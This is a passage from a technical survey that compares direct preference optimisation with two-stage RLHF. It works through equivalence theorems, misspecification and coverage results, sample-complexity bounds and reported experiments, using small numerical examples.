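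Swamy and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming realisability. They consider the best policies out of all conceivable ones, both for the DPO loss and for the version of the loss without a reference policy, and assume that $\Pi$ contains them. Under this assumption the DPO solution is the rescaled product that reinforcement learning aims for, and the two routes end at the same policies. (The published proof omits the rescaling constant. This does no harm, because the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels from every comparison.)

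The argument needs only a weaker condition than realisability, which is that multiplying or dividing any policy in $\Pi$ by the reference policy, and then rescaling, always gives another policy in $\Pi$. DPO's implicit rewards would then be the same functions as those in $R(\Pi)$, apart from a constant for each prompt, and the proof of the simpler theorem would work. The two-policy network doesn't meet this condition either.

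### Whether the reference policy has to agree with the labellers

In the example with a reference policy, the trained model writes B more often than A, although labellers preferred A three times out of four. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that such cases break the equivalence. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

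$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The condition says that the reference policy must not favour the rejected answer so heavily that training fails to reverse the order.

The three-answer example appears to be a counterexample to the "only if" part, because both routes end at the same policy even though the condition fails. For A and B, the left side is $\log(0.10/0.45)$, or $-1.50$, and the right side is $-1.10$ if the observed frequencies reflect the true rewards.

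The disagreement comes from how the proof treats the labels. Yang and colleagues assume in effect that each pair has one label, always in favour of the better answer, so DPO can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the two answers. They compare this with reinforcement learning on the true reward, where the gap is finite. But two-stage training uses a learned reward model, which would also widen its gap without limit if fitted to the same labels, and so would the policy trained on it. This step of the proof also doesn't depend on the condition failing, so it would separate the two methods even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

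Yang and colleagues are still right to warn that a model with a low DPO loss may usually write the rejected answer. The low loss shows only that the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the reference policy. But this can't explain why two-stage training does better because, as they acknowledge, reinforcement learning can end at the same policy.

### Which assumptions hold for real language models

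The theorem with a reference policy assumes exact optimisation, matching reward functions and realisability. It also requires both routes to use the Bradley-Terry model, the same reference policy and the same $\beta$.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is the least troublesome. People's preferences often violate it, but the equivalence requires only that both methods fit the same model, even if that model is wrong. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward produce the same policy even when the labels come from people with different preferences. Suppose labellers as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. No assignment of rewards can produce this cycle, and both methods make the same mistake of giving all three answers equal rewards.

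Optimisation is clearly not exact in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained each model for one pass through the preference data, using a learning rate ten times higher for the reward model than for DPO and half the batch size. They argue that optimisation is "equally imperfect" on both sides and so unlikely to explain a difference in results. The theorem does not guarantee this, because the two routes solve different optimisation problems and errors of the same size could lead them to different policies.

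The objective of their second stage also differs from the theorem's. Their version of online DPO always treats the higher-scoring answer as the winner, whereas the soft-optimal policy depends on how large the gaps between rewards are. In the three-answer example, a procedure designed to reach that policy would label A as better than B only 75% of the time. If A wins every time, minimising the DPO loss keeps raising A's odds over B, so even a perfect optimiser wouldn't bring this version of online DPO to the policy in the theorem.

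The equivalence theorem requires both routes to use the same reference policy. In some of their runs, Swamy and colleagues started online DPO from a policy already trained with DPO and made that policy the new reference. If the second stage were exact, it would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ a second time, which is equivalent to halving $\beta$. In the three-answer example, A's share would rise from 31% to 62%. The theorem doesn't predict a tie between the one-stage and two-stage policies, because the two-stage policy was in effect penalized less for leaving the original reference.

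### Whether a scoring head makes the reward functions match

Swamy and colleagues built their reward models in the usual way, with a linear scoring layer on the same network as the policy, and call this a "relatively faithful implementation" of the matching case. The caution is warranted because sharing a network doesn't guarantee that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions.

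If there were no limits on the network, a reward of the form $\log\pi$ and one from a scoring head would be interchangeable. A scoring head can output any number, while $\log\pi$ is constrained because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one. But adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt makes no difference to either route, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a shift turns any reward function into one that some policy can express.

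There is no such guarantee for a network of fixed size. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) distinguishes ordinary language models, which make their probabilities sum to one at every token, from energy-based models, which only score whole sequences. A reward model with a scoring head is energy-based in this sense. A policy that expressed the same reward would have to account, at each token, for the scores of every answer that could still follow. The scoring head doesn't have to do this because it scores only finished answers.

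A reward model isn't guaranteed to be able to reproduce a policy's implicit reward either. It has to compute the log-probability of every token and add them up by the last token. The original network did part of this work in its output layer, which the developer has replaced with a linear scoring layer. With an internal state of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the output layer would have about 100 million weights, and the scoring layer would have 2,048.

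A policy and a reward model can represent different functions even when every answer is one token long. A policy reads the prompt, computes an internal state and compares it with a fixed list of weights for each possible token. A reward model reads the prompt and the token together, so its later layers can respond to the particular combination. Putting a linear head on the same network is a reasonable approximation to matching reward functions, but it doesn't guarantee the match that the theorem assumes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases where the two don't match and either route can do better.

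### Many policies can fit the data equally well

The theorems show that the two routes have the same set of optimal policies. The 2025 proofs assume "for simplicity" that there is only one optimum, while the later version of Swamy and colleagues' paper states the results for the full sets. These sets can be very large when the number of preference pairs is finite.

Suppose the labellers in the example had compared only A and B, again choosing A three times out of four. The reward model then fits the labels best when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.10, whatever C's reward is. With the same reference policy as before, a reward model that scores C like B leads to the policy (0.25, 0.38, 0.38), and one that scores C like A leads to (0.14, 0.21, 0.64). Both policies are also optimal for DPO, because its loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is the same in both. The two routes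 therefore have the same optimal policies, but a user would see C 38% of the time under the first policy and 64% under the second.

Almost every possible answer is, like C, missing from real preference data. The 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries involve at most about 130,000 different summaries, a tiny fraction of those a model could write. The missing answers leave more freedom than the harmless shifts that affect every answer to a prompt equally.

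This makes realisability a much stronger assumption than it looks. In the version for sets, $\Pi$ has to contain every policy that is optimal for the pairs, including policies that assign absurd probabilities to answers outside them. No network of fixed size can represent all of these policies. Assuming a single optimum avoids this problem, but a finite set of pairs usually doesn't determine one.

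Often there is no optimum. Each pair in a preference dataset usually has just one label, and a network flexible enough to order every pair correctly can always reduce the loss further by widening the margin between the two answers. A margin of 4 reduces the loss on a pair to 0.018, and a margin of 8 reduces it to 0.0003. The policy or reward model that a developer gets then depends on when training stops. Fisch and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and that even preferred answers often end up with a probability near zero. The loss permits this because it depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities and not on their total, so the remaining probability can go to answers outside the data.

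The advantage of online DPO in Swamy and colleagues' experiments doesn't necessarily contradict their theory, though they describe it as doing so. If several policies are optimal for both routes, a run of each method finds only one of them, or something close to one, and these may differ greatly in quality. A gap between the methods would then be compatible with the theorem even if all its assumptions held. Swamy and colleagues don't draw this inference, which rests on the wording of the theorem.

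Which optimum a method reaches depends largely on how training on some answers affects others. Suppose each answer had its own parameter and both methods used gradient descent, with all rewards starting at zero and the policy starting at the reference. Training the reward model only on the comparisons of A and B would raise A's reward by 0.55, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's at zero. DPO would change the policy's parameters in the same way, and both routes would end at (0.20, 0.29, 0.51). In a neural network, answers share parameters, so training on A and B also changes C's reward or probability. A reward model and a policy can generalise to C differently, even if they started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same labels.

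## Proofs that the routes differ when models are limited or data are few

The equivalence proofs assume that a network can represent every policy they require. Shi, Song and colleagues drop this assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (ICML 2026) and ask which method then produces the better policy. They score a policy by its value, which is the KL-penalised reward that reinforcement learning maximises, but calculated with the labellers' true reward instead of an estimate.

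A model class is misspecified if no member of it equals the function it has to learn. A reward model is misspecified if it can't express the true reward, and a policy class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the soft-optimal policy for that reward. To see what these limits do on their own, Shi and colleagues start by assuming unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimisation. They reach the following results:

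| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the soft-optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| Policy class doesn't contain it | Two-stage training at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win; equal if the two classes match |

When neither model is misspecified, the earlier equivalence holds.

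### A policy class that is too small

When the reward model can express the true reward, it can learn that reward exactly from unlimited data, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO chooses from the same policies, so it can at best match this result. Shi and colleagues use an example with three answers to prove that it can also do worse.

Answers A and B each have reward 12, and C has reward 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The network has one adjustable number, $x$, between $-4$ and 4. The network writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1, so it can make A more likely than C, or B more likely than C, but not both.

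The labellers nearly always prefer both A and B to C, so DPO can't fit their choices. Comparisons of A with C push $x$ up, and comparisons of B with C push it down just as hard. DPO settles at $x = 0$, which is the reference policy, so training achieves nothing. Reinforcement learning can sacrifice B. At $x = 4$ the policy writes A 87% of the time and C only 12%, which raises its value from 8.0 to 9.9. (Setting $x$ to $-4$ works equally well and sacrifices A instead.)

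The two methods differ here because DPO has to account for every comparison in the data, including those involving B, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy that rarely writes B loses little by ranking it wrongly. Reinforcement learning's advantage depends on a large reward. If A and B had rewards below 3, the reference policy would be the best this network could do, and the methods would tie.

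Online DPO doesn't help in this example, because it also stays at $x = 0$. In the version Shi and colleagues analyse, the policy generates new pairs, which are labelled according to the true preferences. They choose the pairs by a rule called PILAF, which makes the DPO loss approximate the policy's value as long as rewards are modest and the current fit is good. Here the rewards are large and the fit is poor.

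This affects how to interpret Swamy and colleagues' experiments, which use online DPO in place of reinforcement learning. The theorem doesn't exactly cover their version of online DPO, because the proof uses the labellers' true probabilities. But the advantage that Shi and colleagues prove comes from maximising the reward itself, and using a reward model only to choose the preferred responses for DPO may not provide it.

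Real language models have far more than one adjustable number, but they can be misspecified too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the target is the original model's distribution restricted to answers that a program accepts. That work shows that even a simple program can define a target that no model writing token by token can match. The best policy the network can represent may then be very different from the target.

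### When the data contain some comparisons far more often than others

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) criticise an example of this kind from Shi and colleagues because it relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward and leaves the policy unchanged. They show that DPO can also make a policy worse than before training, even with unlimited and perfectly clean data.

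Their analysis begins with what DPO does when no available policy fits all the preferences. It chooses the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_\pi(y\succ y')\big)$$

Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in the data, $P^*$ is the labellers' true probability of preferring $y$, and $P_\pi$ is the probability predicted by the policy's implicit reward. If some policy fits every comparison, the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO fits the rare comparisons less well in order to fit the common ones better.

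In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The network writes them with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$, and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO therefore concentrates on matching A's lead of 1 over C. With $\beta = 1$ this means setting $\theta$ close to 1, which also makes B, the best answer, much less likely:

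| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Two-stage training | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Two-stage training does better because a sufficiently flexible reward model can fit all three comparisons, however rare some of them are. Reinforcement learning then moves $\theta$ close to $-1$. The example depends on unlimited data, because a reward model trained on only a handful of comparisons with B would also estimate B's reward poorly.

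Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable variables to the DPO loss. These variables absorb differences in reward that would not change the policy. In the example, the rewards of A, B and C, measured relative to C, are 1, 2 and 0. The network can only trade A against B, so when $\beta$ is large, subtracting 1.5 from the rewards of both barely changes the policy that reinforcement learning would find. The adjusted rewards are $-0.5$, 0.5 and 0, which the network can express. AuxDPO can make this adjustment, unlike DPO.

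Gopalan and colleagues report that, in tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. AuxDPO also trains the policy directly, so at least part of DPO's weakness comes from its loss rather than from skipping reinforcement learning.

The way developers collect pairs also causes a problem for a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues show that to produce a good final policy, the reward model should accurately predict reward gaps between answers that this policy would write. Maximum likelihood instead fits the collected pairs on average. They cite Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as further evidence that DPO is not an ideal estimator of reward. That paper's remedy is off-policy correction, a standard technique that reweights old data to stand in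 for samples from a different policy.

### A reward model that is too limited

The three-answer example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 can also be changed to favor DPO. Suppose the policy can be any distribution over the answers, but the reward model has to score C exactly halfway between A and B. It then can't score both A and B above C, and fitting it to the labels gives all three answers the same score. Reinforcement learning on these scores returns the reference policy, which has a value of 8.0. DPO finds the soft-optimal policy, which writes A and B about half the time each and C about three times in a million, and has a value of 11.6.

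Shi and colleagues think this case can arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. For example, OpenAI paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion in InstructGPT. Size is only a rough guide to misspecification, though, because a small network may be able to express a simple reward.

### When both models are too limited

If the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same functions, the two methods perform equally well even though both are misspecified, because the argument behind the equivalence theorem still applies.

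Online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training in this situation. Shi and colleagues change the rewards of A, B and C to 24, 12 and 0 and restrict both models to the one-number family. Ordinary DPO and two-stage training then settle at about $x = 1.5$, which gives a value of 15.6. They stop there because labellers prefer B to C, and fitting that preference requires a smaller $x$. Online DPO raises $x$ at first, which makes the policy write B less often, so comparisons of B with C become rarer and do less to lower $x$. As a result, $x$ rises to its limit of 4, which gives a value of 20.3.

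The new labels add no information in this example, because unlimited data had already revealed every preference. Online DPO does better because it gives more weight to the comparisons that matter for the current policy. In practice, the labels would have to come from people, who would add new information, or from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. The theorem would not cover that reward model, because it would itself be misspecified.

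When one class is strictly larger than the other, either method can win. Some of the constructions are rather contrived. In one, the reward model can express only a single function, which happens to lead to a good policy. In another, two-stage training loses despite its more flexible reward model, but only by about 0.000005 on a value of 0.89. The theorems don't establish how often each method wins or how large the difference usually is.

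Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that the method that learns the better reward also gets the better policy. Their examples show that this depends on what "better" means. In the construction with the tiny loss, two-stage training learns the reward model that fits the labels better but ends with the slightly worse policy.

### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because its token probabilities have to reflect what is likely to come later.

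The soft value of a partial answer, which the earlier calculation without sampling also used, makes this precise. For an answer of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, the value of choosing $a$ is

$$q(a) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\, e^{\,r(a,b)/\beta}$$

The soft-optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each first token $a$ by $e^{q(a)/\beta}$ and then rescales. Its first-token probabilities therefore depend on the reward and on every continuation the reference policy might generate.

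Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses between two first tokens, P and Q, with equal probability. After P it writes a good second token 90% of the time, and after Q only 10% of the time. The values are

$$q(P) = \log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93, \qquad q(Q) = \log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16$$

The policy therefore has to multiply the odds of P against Q by $e^{0.93-0.16}$, or about 2.2, and write P 68% of the time, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token. The next table shows how much the soft-optimal policy has to change each token's log-probability from its value under the reference policy.

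| Answer | Reward | Change at first token | Change at second token | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then good | 1 | +0.31 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| P, then bad | 0 | +0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| Q, then good | 1 | −0.46 | +0.84 | +0.38 |
| Q, then bad | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The totals rise by 0.38 for both good answers and fall by 0.62 for both bad ones, so the gap is 1 in each case, which matches the reward exactly. But how the policy must divide each total between the two tokens depends on how often the reference policy would have followed the first token with a good one, whereas a reward model needs only the rule that the second token should be good.

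Two-stage training changes how the policy learns its token probabilities, but it doesn't make the final policy any simpler, because that policy has to encode the same probabilities as one trained by DPO. A DPO policy has to learn them from labelled pairs. In two-stage training, the labelled pairs only have to teach the reward model the rule about the second token, and the policy can then learn what tends to follow P and Q from as many of its own scored answers as the developer has the compute to generate. Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging is easier than writing rests on a similar asymmetry.

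DPO may have less to learn from the labels than the argument implies, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, which already predicts that good tokens usually follow P. If training can use that knowledge, DPO may need few labelled pairs to adjust the first token correctly.

### Earlier bounds on the number of labels

With a limited number of pairs, both methods estimate rewards imperfectly. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies how quickly the errors of both methods shrink as the number of pairs $n$ grows, for linear models. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the answer. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features.

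They measured how far the resulting policy's true reward falls below the best possible. If the models can express the true reward and the soft-optimal policy, then the part of the shortfall due to limited data is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for two-stage training}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

Both methods also lose some reward because of the KL penalty. Suppose both models have 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$. Ignoring constants, two-stage training has the smaller bound below 100,000 pairs, and DPO has the smaller bound above it. With 10,000 pairs, the bounds are 0.32 for two-stage training and 1.0 for DPO. With a million, they are 0.03 and 0.01. These bounds therefore don't favor two-stage training in general.

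Nika and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ for DPO to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its bound $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ too. The method with fewer features to learn then has the smaller bound. If the policy needed ten times as many features as the reward model, DPO's bound would be about three times as large. They expect this difference to be greater in tasks with several successive decisions, which fits the argument about token values.

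Nika and colleagues also considered a linear reward model that can't express the true reward. Two-stage training then has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO has a different additional error, which a developer can reduce by lowering $\beta$. But lowering $\beta$ also increases $d_P/(\beta n)$, so the developer needs more pairs to benefit. Shi and colleagues likewise found that DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is misspecified.

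### A sparse reward that DPO makes dense

Shi and colleagues showed that two-stage training can need fewer labels even when both models have the same number of features and neither is misspecified. They used a sparse reward, in which most features have zero weight. As motivation, they cite an experiment in which a reward model built on a frozen pretrained network worked well with only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

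Their task requires an answer of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with the reward

$$r(a,b) = \beta\, w^\top \psi(a) + \beta\, e_1^\top \psi(a,b)$$

The vectors $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(a,b)$ each hold $d$ features, and only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w$ are non-zero. The vector $e_1$ selects the first feature of the token pair. Shi and colleagues give both methods the correct weights for the second token, so each method has to learn only the weights for the first.

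A reward model has to learn $w$, which is sparse. A policy also has to include the value of what may follow the first token, and Shi and colleagues design the features so that this value depends on all $d$ features of $a$. Its first-token weights are therefore dense. They measure error as the average squared mistake in predicting the reward gap between the two answers in each pair of the data set:

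| Method | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to $k$ non-zero weights | $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | $d/n$ |

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, $k \log d$ is about 345. Ignoring constants, the restricted reward model therefore has about a third of DPO's error for the same number of labels, or needs about a third of the labels for the same error. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, but only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2 \log d$, about 7 million pairs in this example.

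The threefold advantage depends on finding the best set of 50 features, and an exhaustive search would mean trying about $10^{85}$ sets. The penalised reward model avoids this search, but its guarantee is much weaker. At a million pairs, its error bound is 0.019, while $d/n$ is 0.001. Its bound is smaller than DPO's only below about 2,900 pairs, where the proof that DPO must do badly doesn't apply. The theorem therefore doesn't establish any advantage for the method that a developer could run in practice.

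The comparison also uses a sparse estimator only for the reward model. Developers normally fit reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, which in this task would give an error bound of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's. Neural networks may favour simple functions without an explicit restriction, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Direct training may not have to ignore sparsity either. The dense part of the policy's weights comes from the value of the second token. In this task, both methods know the features, the reference policy and the second-token weights, so both can calculate that value without any labels. A direct learner could subtract the dense part and then search for the $k$ remaining weights, as the reward model does. The lower bound for DPO excludes this approach because it treats the dense part as unknown. Reinforcement learning effectively calculates the dense part,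 which may be its real advantage here.

### Where the guarantees on policy quality separate

Because a smaller error in the fitted reward doesn't guarantee a better policy, Shi and colleagues also compare how far each policy's value falls below the best possible. With the restricted reward model, two-stage training has a shortfall of at most order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$. DPO's shortfall is at least of order $d^2/n$, again provided that $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$.

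Two-stage training provably wins only where its upper bound is below DPO's lower bound. Ignoring constants, that happens when

$$d^2\log d \;<\; n \;<\; \frac{d^3}{k\log d}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the lower end of the range is 6.9 million pairs and the upper end is 2.9 million, so no number of pairs satisfies both conditions. If we also ignore the logarithm at the lower end, the range runs from 1 million to 2.9 million. A sparser reward with $k = 10$ gives a range even if we keep the logarithm, from about 7 million to 14 million pairs. Even 7 million pairs is about a hundred times the size of the Reddit summarisation dataset.

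Above this range, the bounds no longer show which method is better, because DPO's lower bound shrinks faster than the upper bound for two-stage training. With the penalised reward model, the bounds don't separate the methods in any range. The methods may still perform differently outside these ranges, and the unknown constants could shift the ranges considerably. But the theorem can't explain a gap observed with tens of thousands of pairs.

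The proof also depends on an unusual setting. Both answers in every training pair repeat a single token, so labellers would compare answers such as "red red" and "blue blue". The lower bound for DPO uses a vocabulary and reference policy chosen after training to expose whatever error remains in the weights. The theorems don't extend directly to answers of three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues say the intuition about token values still holds for longer answers and other kinds of model, which is plausible but unproven.

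### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2-large, an old language model with 774 million parameters, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about the safety and quality of answers. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. They treated the scores of an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward, so that the true reward was known, and then trained policies on 10,000 prompts. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

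Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. The results matched the theory. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when the reward was accurate and the policy was limited, while online DPO won when the reward model was limited and the policy was fully trainable. Online DPO also won when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

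The two wins for online DPO do little to explain why reinforcement learning can beat direct fitting, because online DPO had better information about the true reward. Its training pairs were labeled with exact preference probabilities from the judge, while reinforcement learning had only the limited reward model's scores. The comparison with an accurate reward is fairer because both methods had access to the judge. In that experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a loss that fits the reward gap between two sampled answers, so reinforcement learning could use the size of each gap directly.

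They tested the claim about limited data separately. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and compared how well the two had learned the preferences. They ran the comparison once with labels for which answer was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. With both kinds of label, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. Both models had reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, so DPO's disadvantage wasn't simply a failure to fit the data.

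This is better evidence for two-stage training than the sparse-reward theorem, because the reward model had no special restriction and the number of pairs was realistic. But it doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward was sparse or whether token values caused DPO's errors. A separate reward model could generalise better for other reasons. They also used largely the same training settings for both methods and say they didn't tune them extensively, so part of the gap could come from settings that suited the reward model better.

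## Proofs about answers that the preference data do not cover

Direct training can also go wrong on answers that no labeller compared. In two-stage training, the KL penalty applies to the answers the policy generates. The DPO loss includes only the answers in the preference pairs, so it can leave the probability of every other answer uncontrolled. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this makes DPO more dependent than two-stage training on the range of answers in its data. They offer this difference as one explanation for the success of online methods.

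### An answer that never appears in a pair

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and C is gibberish. The reference policy writes A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million. Labellers compared A with B four times and chose A three times. Nobody compared C with anything. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss can't distinguish between these two policies, because A is three times as likely as B under both:

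| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | DPO loss on the four labels | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 75% | 25% | almost 0 | 2.25 | 0.13 |
| Gibberish policy | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | 2.25 | 12.1 |

Two-stage training can distinguish these policies because the gibberish policy would mostly generate C and incur a large penalty each time. It would be soft-optimal only if the reward model scored C 15.6 higher than A, whereas A's lead over B is only 1.1.

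*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) had already given an example of this kind. In it, a policy that writes an unseen answer 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, but PPO never produces that policy because the reference policy gives the answer zero probability. Song and colleagues object that earlier examples relied on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and on labellers who always agree, and their proof avoids both assumptions.

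### Two coverage conditions

Coverage describes how well the preference pairs represent the answers a policy may produce. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by how much more often another policy writes an answer than the reference does. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

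for every policy, prompt and answer. Local coverage requires such a constant, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$.

For DPO, they assume that the implicit reward is close to the true reward on average over the reference policy's answers, which is roughly the best that supervised learning can guarantee. They point out that the usual claim that DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent requires a stronger assumption, that the implicit reward is right for every answer.

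Average accuracy isn't enough without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy in the example never writes C, and the soft-optimal policy writes A 75% of the time and B 25%. A DPO policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low writes A 68% of the time and B 23%. It still predicts the labellers' choices between A and B perfectly, but it writes C the remaining 9.5% of the time. Because the reference policy never does, the KL divergence is infinite and the DPO policy's penalised reward is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists when global coverage fails, and prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation, another direct method.

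Language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. If the reference probability of C were $10^{-100}$, which is plausible for a long string of gibberish, the divergence would be about 22.

For two-stage training, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the trained policy must earn at least enough extra reward to cover its own. It can gain at most $2R'$, and its KL divergence therefore can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage up to that distance is then sufficient. If $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, the shortfalls in true penalised reward are at most of order

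$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{2R'/\beta}\,\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\text{ for two-stage training}$$

The global constant is too large to be useful for language models. At least one of the roughly $10^{235}$ possible 50-token answers must have a reference probability of $10^{-235}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that answer would make $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{235}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can also be very large. With a KL limit of 2, a policy that writes some answer 10% of the time may have multiplied that answer's probability by around $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

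Song and colleagues concede that the separation depends on the limit on the reward model's scores. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, their counterexample would defeat two-stage training as well. Their result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because a bounded reward model can't match an unbounded implicit reward. They defend limiting only the reward model by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise its scores but have no equally natural way to limit a policy's implicit rewards.

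The proof shows only that the accuracy condition allows the bad policy, not that DPO training would reach it. Training starts at the reference policy, where C is extremely rare, so C becomes common only if training on A and B happens to raise its probability.

### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues tested the explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the human pairs and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from answers that the current policy generates. It needs no reward model because these answers don't have to be labelled or scored. If DPO's only problem were that it doesn't control the probability of answers missing from the preference data, HyPO should match two-stage training.

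They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit summarisation data, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

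HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and produced better summaries. With three random seeds and a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each method, the gain is less certain for the smaller model than for the larger one. When training of the larger model continued for five passes through the data, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO did.

In a test on general chat, HyPO and DPO each fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 26.0% before fine-tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

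These gains show that a policy's own samples can be useful even when nobody evaluates them, because they let the developer measure how far the policy has drifted. But HyPO's win rates on summarisation were below those reported for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain everything online training contributes, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

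### When answers outside the data are the right ones

Putting more probability on unseen answers can also be correct. Song and colleagues show that if the best answer is missing from the data and the model can infer its quality, a good learner should make even the preferred answers less likely, as DPO often does.

Suppose labellers compare only A and B, whose true rewards are 1 and 5.5. In the features that the model uses, B lies exactly halfway between A and an unseen answer C. A linear model that learns the difference between A and B will infer a reward of 10 for C. If the reference policy writes each answer a third of the time and $\beta = 1$, the soft-optimal policy writes C 99% of the time. B's share falls from 33% to 1%, although labellers preferred it in the comparisons. (The published example has the two reward weights the wrong way round, which would make C the worst answer.)

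Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features. The pairs covered only 50 answers and left out the best one, but both DPO and reinforcement learning raised its probability. In another simulation, with 500 answers and no shared features, DPO gave more probability to unseen answers without evidence that they were good. Coverage therefore depends on both how the model generalises and which answers are in the pairs, so counting the missing answers overstates the problem.

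### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

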